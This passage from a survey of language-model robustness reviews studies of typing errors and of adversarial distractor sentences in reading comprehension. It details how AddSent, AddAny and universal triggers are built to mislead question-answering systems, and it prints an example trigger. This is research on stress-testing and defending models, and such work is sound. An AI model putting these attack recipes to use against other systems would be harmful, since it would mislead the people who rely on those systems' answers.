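| Source of the errors | 10 per 100 words | 40 per 100 | 70 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
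| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

They suggest that MulTypo's errors do less harm because the model saw similar ones in training. The table is weak evidence for this, because the three sources may also differ in how often they change a number or a meaning. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, and the random program is not described as protecting numbers. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where numbers matter less, accuracy at 40 errors per 100 words was nearly the same for all three sources (48.8%, 50.2% and 49.3%).

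Comparing languages gives another indirect test, since models are trained on far more English than Bengali. The next table shows how much of its score on error-free text each family of models lost when the text had 10 typing errors per 100 words.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
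| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

The losses are mostly larger for Hindi and Bengali, which fits the first premise. Russian fits it less well, because there is plenty of Russian text to train on. Qwen3 lost less in German, French and Russian than in English. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differs between languages.

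All the languages in MulTypo have alphabets or similar scripts. People who write Chinese usually type the sound of a word and let software convert it to characters, so a slip can produce a valid but wrong character. Zhao and colleagues did not model such errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most studies of typos have concentrated on English, and examines the errors that arise in typing Japanese. The losses outside English may be much larger. On a set of Chinese arithmetic problems, Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard errors lowered scores by 30 points, while added filler words did not lower them.

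### Restoring a word and using it

Moffett and Dhingra found that GPT-4 restores misspelled words about as well as people do, which supports the second premise for strong models. Their result does not show that a model also restores the words while doing another task. If models always did so, correcting the text beforehand would make no difference.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested typing errors in French in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They edited questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, review ratings and mathematics, by omitting apostrophes, omitting accents, or replacing characters with neighbouring ones on a French keyboard. They left numbers unchanged. In the stronger version of each edit, omitting apostrophes changed about 5% of the words, and the other two edits changed about 10%. At that strength, keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of six Qwen3 and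 Gemma 3 models by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and did more harm than the other two edits.

They then ran the altered questions through LanguageTool, an ordinary spelling and grammar checker. Over all three kinds of edit, the models had lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the checker's corrections recovered between 0.2 and 0.9. For Qwen3-14B, they recovered 0.8 of the 1.3 points lost. These models encode much more information about French than the checker does, so if its corrections helped, the models had probably not been making full use of that information. But the gains are small, and Zhu and colleagues' spell-checker gave no clear benefit in English.

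### Answers close to a tie

The third premise is that a recovered word works as well as one spelled correctly. If it works even slightly worse, the answer can change when the model's two most probable answers are nearly tied. Yu and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had first answered correctly into quarters by the gap between its two most probable answers. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gap had the highest rate of answers that turned wrong.

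A model can therefore lose less accuracy without handling typing errors any better. If it assigns higher probabilities to its answers, the same disturbance changes fewer of them. The model's loss can help distinguish better handling of errors from higher confidence, because it rises when the correct answer becomes less probable, even if the model's answer stays the same. The table gives the effect of the stronger edits, averaged over all three kinds.

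| Model | Accuracy lost | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 points | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 points | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 points | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.3 points | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.2 points | 0.017 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.6 points | 0.024 |

In both families, larger models lost less accuracy to typos, but their probabilities were no steadier. In Gemma 3, typos disturbed the probabilities more in larger models. These models were badly overconfident, which exaggerates changes in the loss, so this trend may not mean much. Still, some of the apparent robustness of larger models may come from being better at the task rather than at reading typos.

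Sometimes a model fails because it copies an error. On HumanEval, where a model must write a short program that passes a set of tests, Romanou and colleagues found that edits to words lowered the score of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. They explain that the models copied the errors into their code. For instance, when the prompt split "number" into "numbe r", the program did too, and it could not run even though its logic was right. This is still a failure, because a careful programmer would have corrected the name, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the request.

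### Larger models lose less, but they still lose

Brittlebench is the broadest test of typing errors on commercial models in this section. Its main results cover six collections of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which draws on exams in many subjects. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimum reasoning, and six open models. In the version with typing errors, each word outside equations had a 50% chance of receiving one.

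*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) includes a question with errors in about 30% of its words, which begins "Which ov thr following fallacies". Brittlebench's questions would typically look worse than this, and few people send text that garbled.

The most prominent figures for edits to words are drops of 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. For each model, Romanou and colleagues report the most damaging of six edits, which include adding typos, deleting common short words, merging words, splitting them, and inserting spaces. Typos were the worst edit for GPT-5, but the worst for Opus 4.5 was inserting runs of up to ten spaces. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points on average, and by only about 2% on MMLU.

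The table gives the drops from typos alone. The last column averages the results for three kinds of correctly spelled paraphrase written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with typos | Drop with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 points | 0.1 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 points | 0.4 points |
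| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 points | gain of 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 points | gain of 2.6 |

Typos lowered GPT-5's score about twice as much as Opus 4.5's, but GPT-5 also lost 5 points when the questions were merely reworded. Beyond the effect of rewording, typos lowered GPT-5's score by about 4.3 points and Opus 4.5's by about 4.2. The two models may therefore handle misspellings about equally well and differ in how they react to any change of wording. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o may have made some questions clearer when it rewrote them, as the gains for Llama 3.1 suggest. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six collections, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's drop runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

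Typing errors hurt larger models less, though the loss in points shrinks slowly with size. Qwen3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters and 7.5 with 32 billion, while Llama 3.1 lost 9.3 with 8 billion and 7.1 with 70 billion. These figures understate the improvement because weaker models start closer to the score they would get by guessing. If guessing gives roughly 25%, the smaller Llama 3.1 lost half of its margin over guessing, the larger one lost 18%, and Opus 4.5 lost 8%.

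The other studies mostly found that larger models lose less to typing errors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with 10 errors per 100 words, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its score on error-free text, and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest OLMo 2 model lost 9.5%, and the largest lost 4.3%. In Qwen3, however, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the one in between lost 8.2%.

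Model size is not the only thing that affects how much accuracy a model loses to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. On one dataset, the models had to decide which of 60 things a user wanted from a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean requests, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is about the same size and scored 62.4% on clean requests, but lost only 1.3 points.

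Ganesh and colleagues used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the figure of 1.3 points (six or seven requests) could easily have been different. The ten-point gap between the two models is much less likely to be due to chance. It must come from how they were trained or how they respond to the prompt, so a larger model would not automatically have the same advantage. The requests average fewer than seven words, which leaves little context for working out what a misspelled word was meant to be. This may explain why some models' scores fell so much.

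The most recent commercial models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. None tested the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Larger models tend to have smaller losses, which gives some reason to expect the same of these newer models, but the case of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 suggests that a model's robustness can't be reliably inferred from its general ability.

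### The share of variance due to wording

Romanou and colleagues also report that changes of wording account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. It is easy to misread this as a loss of half its accuracy. The calculation takes every version of every question and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, then

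total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. The second term is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It is largest, at 0.25, for a question the model gets right in half of the versions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

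Suppose a model always gets 80 out of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, of that, so the brittleness score is about 20%.

The table of right and wrong answers and the score of 20% would look the same if the edits had no effect but the model chose its words partly at random and got those 10 questions right half the time, however they were worded. With only one run per version, Romanou and colleagues cannot tell the two cases apart, so they treat the score as an upper limit. They set the temperature of Opus 4.5 to zero, which should remove most of the randomness, though not necessarily all of it.

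A model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right and is unstable on the other 2 has a brittleness score of about 50%, because there is hardly any other variance. The score was roughly 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones. It covers every edit in Brittlebench, including added quotation marks and personas, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from typing errors.

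Typos can still change which model scores higher. In the Brittlebench averages, Qwen3-32B leads Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points on clean questions but trails it by 0.4 points on questions with typos. Across the open models, a single edit of any kind changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Many of those changes must be between models with nearly equal scores, so the figure reflects the small gaps between models more than the size of the losses.

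### Whether reasoning helps

Several standard ways of improving a model's answers do little to make it more robust to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow instructions, raised scores but often left the loss from typos as large as before. Adding up to three solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions hardly changed.

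Whether reasoning helps models handle typing errors is disputed. Writing out intermediate steps could help a model correct an error, but it could also let an early misreading affect more of the later steps. In an example from Gan and colleagues, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas" in a problem about how many novels someone had written. The model then reversed the relation between this year's number and last year's, and carried the mistake through to its final answer.

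Romanou and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on questions with typos, deleted short words or extra spaces.

| Opus 4.5 | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steps | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With steps | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

The edits lowered accuracy by 0.41 points less when the model reasoned step by step. This difference is statistically significant, as expected with 83,870 questions, but it is small. The edits raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without step-by-step reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it, so the model made about a third more errors in both cases. Reasoning made the model more accurate on every version of the questions but not noticeably less sensitive to the edits.

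Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.4 lost more to keyboard errors with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points) than off (9.3). The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Romanou and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Reasoning | Prompt asks for steps | Built-in reasoning mode |
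| Edits | Typos, deleted words and spaces, pooled | One wrong letter in 10% of words |
| Questions | 83,870, all multiple-choice | 400, from four different tasks |

Chance could also account for the difference in Zhu and colleagues' small sample. In the test on Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program could not extract an answer. If the edits made answers harder to extract, leaving those questions out would understate the drop in scores. The same three edits lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results but only 2.79 points in this test, though a different weighting of the six collections could also explain that gap. The standard prompt for multiple-choice questions also allowed a model to reason before it answered, so it isn't clear how different the two conditions were.

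Romanou and colleagues think that reasoning helps only when the edits leave the reasoning intact. GPT-5 rated the quality of Opus 4.5's reasoning steps from 0 to 100. The edits lowered the average rating by two to three points, and correct answers tended to have better-rated steps. That fits their explanation, but hard questions could also produce both poor steps and wrong answers without one causing the other. A better test would turn one model's built-in reasoning mode on and off, using the same typos and several thousand questions. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that reasoning does not eliminate the loss.

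### Questions from people without lawyers

A drop of a few points matters more when the people who make the errors are also the least able to check the answer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, raise this problem for people who go to court without a lawyer. At least one party has no lawyer in about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year. Tests of legal ability use questions that experts have already organized, so Lou and Shin regard the scores as an upper bound on how well a model can help someone who describes their own case.

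Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and inserted a typo in every fourth, third or second word. Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, generally became less accurate, but the losses were uneven, and more typos did not always lead to a lower score. The ranking of the three models also changed. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions from such a small sample, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026.

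GPT-4.1-nano sometimes detected the errors. It began several answers by saying that the question probably contained a typo, although the prompt asked only for the answer. Some typos were harder to undo than a misspelled long word. In the example Lou and Shin print, a valuation made "on demand" of a client became one made "no demand". Most readers would work out the intended phrase, but an edit like this comes close to changing the facts of the case.

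Lou and Shin fear that progress will widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because developers improve their models on well-written questions. Their experiment cannot test this, since that would require giving the same clean and misspelled questions to several generations of models. The results for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in French suggest that the loss from typing errors may well shrink. The other faults they describe are harder to fix by improving the models. Court officials report that people without lawyers often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Even a model that can read "edtimates" as "estimates" has no way to restore a date that the writer never mentioned.

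## Adding a sentence to change a reading-comprehension answer

A distractor leaves every word of the original passage in place, so a wrong answer cannot come from an altered word. The error must lie in how the system chooses the sentence that answers the question. Jia and Liang wrote four programs that add text to SQuAD paragraphs. The main one, AddSent, produced the sentence about Jeff Dean.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

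AddSent turns the question into a statement about something else. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes what the question is about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and it replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same grammatical kind in a table of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
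2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, each with one fake answer chosen by hand, such as "Jeff Dean" for people. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a name of any particular kind, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules join the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
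4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This black-box attack makes at most five attempts per question. If the first step changes no words, or if no version survives, AddSent leaves the paragraph unchanged.

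AddOneSent skips the trial and adds one of the surviving versions at random, so it needs no access to the system, and every system receives the same sentence.

### Searching for ten harmful words

AddAny searches for any ten words that mislead the system, whether or not they are grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that misleads the system most. For an eight-word question, one pass takes about 280 queries. If three passes fail, the program adds four more sequences and runs up to three further passes on all five, which can bring the total to about 5,000 queries.

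The search requires the system's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a system gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 95% and splits the remaining 5% among answers that share no words with it. The expected F1 is then 0.95. If putting "city" in the third position lowers the expected F1 to 0.80 and "move" lowers it to 0.70, AddAny keeps "move", even though the system still answers "Prague".

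The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The program does not prevent it from contradicting the correct answer, but Jia and Liang checked 100 successful sequences and found none that contradicted it. AddCommon runs the same search with only common words, to test whether a system still fails when the search does not specifically include words from the question.

### Scores of systems and people

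Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The table gives F1 scores for BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another recurrent system from the same period.

| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| AddOneSent | 39.0% | 41.8% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| AddSent | 27.3% | 29.4% | 34.3% | 34.2% |
| AddCommon | 38.9% | 51.0% | 41.7% | 52.6% |
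| AddAny | 7.6% | 11.7% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

AddAny lowered the average F1 of the four systems to 6.7%. Because Jia and Liang had developed their programs on these systems, they also ran AddSent on twelve others. AddSent lowered the average F1 of all sixteen from 75.4% to 36.4%.

With AddOneSent, the sixteen systems average 46.6%, so about three quarters of the loss occurs without any choice among sentences. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the sentence is constructed, whereas in the attacks on sentiment classifiers, nearly all the loss came from the search for the right misspelling.

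Systems that scored higher on the original questions were not reliably harder to mislead. Logistic regression, a simple baseline, fell from 50.4% to 23.2% under AddSent, keeping 46% of its score. The BiDAF ensemble started thirty points higher but kept only 43% of its score. Mnemonic Reader had the highest score under AddSent, 46.6%. Jia and Liang suggest that it is better at connecting distant parts of the paragraph, which would help it gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

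For comparison, three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% with AddOneSent and 79.5% with AddSent, which counts only the worst of up to five results. If five groups each erred independently on 7.4% of the unaltered questions, at least one group would err on 32% of them, so counting only the worst result could by itself explain the whole 13-point fall. When people gave a wrong answer on an altered paragraph, they took it from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

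### Which sentences succeed

In 100 cases where AddSent misled the BiDAF ensemble, the added sentence changed a name in 75, used an antonym in 33 and changed a number or date in 17. Some added sentences barely resembled answers. For example, one system was asked how Kenya curbs corruption and answered "corruption", based on the added sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

The systems were more likely to keep answering correctly when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the questions it answered correctly and 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word, which may remove most of a short question's resemblance to the distractor,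 while a long question still shares many words with it. One would expect both patterns if the system compares the question with each sentence and picks the closest match.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked more closely at which words have to match. They studied *QANet* (2018), which reads with convolution and attention instead of a recurrent network. Their method, integrated gradients, moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and adds up how much each word contributes to the probability of the answer along the way.

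In one example, the question was whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. The system gave "Super" little weight, and a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled it. In another, the question was where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. The system gave "Australia" a lot of weight, and a distractor that placed Adelaide seventh in New Zealand did not mislead it. When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "Australia" back into this distractor and moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph, the system gave the wrong answer.

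They then sorted 1,000 of AddSent's attempts. When the distractor lacked a noun or adjective that the system relied on, 63% of the attempts failed, compared with 40% otherwise. This 23-point gap supports the matching explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The distractors also transfer between systems, though AddSent's do so far better than AddAny's. AddSent sentences chosen to mislead the single Match-LSTM model lowered BiDAF's score to 40.3%, compared with 34.3% for sentences chosen for BiDAF itself. With AddAny, the corresponding scores were 57.1% and 4.8%. AddAny therefore seems to succeed largely by exploiting quirks of the individual network, whereas AddSent exploits a weakness that the systems share.

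### From wrong answers to a lack of understanding

Jia and Liang built their test because they doubted that high scores on SQuAD showed real understanding of language. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The added sentences do not answer the question, and people who read them still give the correct answer.
2. A system that understood the passage and the question would also keep its answer.
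3. All sixteen systems often give up the correct answer, and the main four nearly always do so for words in the added sentence.
4. Therefore these systems do not understand what they read, and part of their ordinary score comes from matching words.

The human scores support the first premise, and the third is a measurement. The second needs a small correction. People lost 3.4 points with AddOneSent even though they presumably understood the passages, so understanding makes such errors rare rather than impossible. But the systems lost about 29 points, which is hard to explain by occasional carelessness.

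The main objection is that the systems had never trained on paragraphs like these. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that in most SQuAD paragraphs the answer lies in a sentence built much like the question. A system that picks the most similar sentence is therefore rarely wrong in training, so it doesn't learn to check whether the sentence is about the right person or year. On this view, the failures come from a gap in the training data and are weak evidence about what the networks could learn.

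Jia and Liang had already tried adding distractors to the training data. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, without the crowdworkers, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered paragraphs together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, with almost no loss on ordinary questions. They then tested it on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses other fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored 39.2%, and the original scored 34.3%. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

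### A small dose of altered examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned the objection into a general test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took a trained system, trained it further on a small number of altered examples, and tested it again on both ordinary and altered ones. They used Adversarial SQuAD and sets of sentence pairs in which a system must judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

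| Effect of the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer | Alterations that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered score rises and the ordinary score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Adding "and true is true" to a sentence |
| Neither score changes much | The model itself has a weakness | Misspellings |
| The ordinary score falls | The two sets of data conflict in some way | Distractors in SQuAD |

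Training on just 100 examples with the meaningless phrase closed over 90% of one system's gap. Extra training did little to close the gap for misspellings, even in a version of that system that also read individual characters. Missing training data therefore seems easier to make up for with some irrelevant additions than with misspelled words.

The result for distractors is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on 400 altered examples, BiDAF regained more than 60% of the performance it had lost, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by about 7%. Liu and colleagues think it probably exploited the fact that the distractor always comes last. Learning to ignore the last sentence would explain both changes, because the system would avoid the distractor but also miss correct answers in that position. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024), a later attempt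 to refine the method, discusses the same suspicion that the system had overfitted to accidental features of the test.

### Distractors that vary

Wang and Bansal's program, AddSentDiverse, removes the two clues that BiDAF had learned. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and takes a fake answer of the right type from the answers to other SQuAD questions, so a model can't recognize distractors by a repeated name. Wang and Bansal trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which a fifth of the examples contained distractors. The table gives F1 scores, using the worst result where there were several distractors.

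| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | Random place | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7% | 42.5% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| With AddSent | 83.8% | 79.6% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

Training with varied distractors lowered the score on the standard AddSent test by less than 3 points and raised scores on the other tests by 17 to 30 points. The distractor's position mattered much more than the fake answer it contained. A system trained with distractors only at the start of the passage scored 79.8% when the test also put them at the start, but 60.2% when it put them at the end. A system trained with a fixed set of fake answers scored about 4 points lower when the test used new ones.

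Wang and Bansal also used WordNet to mark each word in the passage or question that had a synonym or antonym in the other. With varied training, these marks raised the AddSent score to 78.9% and restored nearly all of the small loss on ordinary questions. Without varied training, the marks barely helped, and the score was 44.6%. The system had the information it needed to tell "domestic" from "foreign", but training on ordinary SQuAD questions did too little to teach it to use that information. The test favors the marks, however, because AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet. Only a third of the final system's remaining errors came from the distractor, and most of the rest were on questions it also got wrong without one.

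These results refute the strong form of the argument, that networks of this kind cannot learn to tell a relevant sentence from a similar one. The weaker form still holds, because the systems that scored 75% on SQuAD in 2017 did not make this distinction, whatever the reason, and their scores did not reveal the failure. The people in the experiment had no special training on distractors either, although over a lifetime of reading they would have seen many passages in which two people did similar things in different years.

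It is also unclear how well the retrained system would handle other kinds of distractors. Wang and Bansal varied where they placed the distractor and which fake answer it contained, but they used the same rules for altering the question in both training and testing. A system could learn to recognise sentences made by those rules. A fairer test would use distractors that people had written freely.

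### One word sequence for many questions

AddSent and AddAny generate new text for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal trigger, a single sequence that works on every question of a given type.

For questions that begin with "where", *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* fixes the false answer "new york" and searches for words to put around it. The search applies the method from *HotFlip* to whole words. It puts the current sequence, called a trigger, in front of a batch of paragraphs, averages the gradients over the batch, and replaces a word with the one that should most raise the probability of "new york". Then it moves to another batch. Averaging makes the trigger general, because a word that helps on only one paragraph has little effect on the average. One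 finished trigger is "; : ' where new york may area where they", which a reader wouldn't take for information about where something happened.

The table shows how often each system gave exactly the false answer on SQuAD's development set. Wallace and colleagues had access only to BiDAF's gradients. For the last column, they replaced the false answer in the finished trigger with a different one and kept the other words the same.

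| Question | False answer | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo vectors | BiDAF, new false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "donald trump" | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 40.8% |
| When | "january 2014" | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
| Where | "new york" | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 49.2% |
| Why | a violent phrase | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 44.5% |

The same string, added regardless of the passage or the rest of the question, determined the answer to almost half of the "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" did not make it less effective, apparently because the surrounding words lead the system to choose whatever place name appears among them. The triggers' success on other systems varied, but an attacker could improve it by deleting words. A shortened "why" trigger succeeded 72.9% of the time on the system with ELMo vectors, which come from a pretrained language model.

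The triggers seem to work only partly because they contain words that usually appear next to answers. In SQuAD, "because" is the word most characteristic of the text just before the answer to a "why" question, and the "why" trigger contains it. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers only from such words, even the best did only slightly better than the false answer alone. Word order also matters, since shuffling the trigger usually weakened it.

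Cutting each question down to its first word gave stronger evidence that BiDAF matches types of answer. The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. A reader asked only "when?" cannot choose among the dates in a passage, so some success is unsurprising, but BiDAF chose the trigger's date every time, which needs explaining. Given the full question, it chose that date 44% of the time, so the remaining words do guide BiDAF, but often not enough to stop it from choosing a date in the right surroundings.

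### Later systems on the same test

For a while, scores on SQuAD rose much faster than resistance to distractors. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) lists scores for many systems from the SQuAD leaderboard. Two of them, MEMEN and Conductor-net, were less than a point apart on ordinary questions (82.7% and 81.9%) but 17 points apart under AddSent (36.3% and 53.5%).

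Pretrained encoders did much better. The table gives F1 for systems fine-tuned on SQuAD without distractors. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the figures for BERT base and DeBERTa, and *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports those for the three systems listed between them.

| System | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
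| BiDAF | 75.5% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
| BERT base | – | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| BERT large | 90.3% | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| RoBERTa large | 93.5% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| ELECTRA large | 94.4% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| DeBERTa large | – | 89.1% | 86.5% |

With AddOneSent, BiDAF lost 30 points, BERT large 10, ELECTRA large 5.4 and people 3.4. The later systems' smaller losses weaken the objection about training data, because those systems had no distractors in their SQuAD training either. Their gains came from pretraining and better design. The AddSent column may exaggerate the improvement. Jia and Liang counted only the worst result for each question, so a later study that averages over all the distractors would report a higher score for the same system. AddOneSent largely avoids this problem.

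Training on other difficult material helps the weaker encoders most. *Models in the Loop* reports that training on questions people wrote while looking for ones a model got wrong raised BERT large from 73.7% to 80.1% under AddSent, but RoBERTa large by only one point. Another approach adds small harmful changes to the word vectors during training. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that this approach is not designed to defend against distractors. Later versions help a little. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% for RoBERTa base, and Wu and colleagues raised BERT base by 3.8 points and DeBERTa large by 0.8.

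### Retraining small models

Small encoders can still fail badly. Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, used GPT-3.5 to write five distractors for each SQuAD question. Adding one of them to the end of the paragraph lowered ELECTRA-Small's F1 from 83.9% to about 29%. Some of these distractors are doubtful tests. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, and the added text compared those committees to elephants in the savannah. A reader would dismiss this as absurd, but it does answer the question. In a sample of 100 errors, 29 involved distractors that kept some of the question's nouns in this way.

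Retraining on one distractor per paragraph raised the score to 84.2% on the same kind of test. The retrained model scored 34.4% with two distractors at the end and 24.1% with one at the start. Models trained with four or five distractors at the end scored above 75% with any number at the end and above 70% with two to five at the start, but below 40% with one at the start.

Marcus has no explanation for the exception. One explanation that fits the scores is that these models learned to distrust a sentence if it came last or if several other sentences also echoed the question. A single distractor at the start meets neither condition. If this is right, even the models that seemed robust had learned more about the arrangement of the distractors than about their content.

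Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report that retraining almost eliminated the drop in accuracy that AddSent caused in ELECTRA-base, a model with 110 million parameters. The model gave exactly the right answer to 68.9% of AddSent examples before retraining and 89.9% afterward, when it scored 90.7% on ordinary questions. Retraining raised ELECTRA-small's score on AddSent from 54.0% to 66.6%, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 78.2% to 62.9%. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that a larger model can learn to resist distractors without losing accuracy on ordinary questions.

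There is good reason to doubt the size of this gain. The retraining used AddSent's own examples and 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, which is the number of questions in SQuAD's development set, and AddSent draws its questions from that set. The paper does not explain how training and test questions were kept apart. If the same questions occur in both, the model may have memorised their answers, which would also explain why its ordinary score rose by 5 points after brief retraining. The error analysis also casts doubt on the accuracy figure of 54%. It counts 2,089 errors by ELECTRA-small, and its own breakdown gives a total of 3,560 examples, which would make the accuracy 41%.

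### Large language models

There appear to be no published AddSent scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which compares Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on ordinary and adversarial versions of several tests, including SQuAD. All three models did substantially worse on the adversarial question-answering tests. GPT-4's F1 score also fell by 14 points when *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four plausible fake paragraphs.

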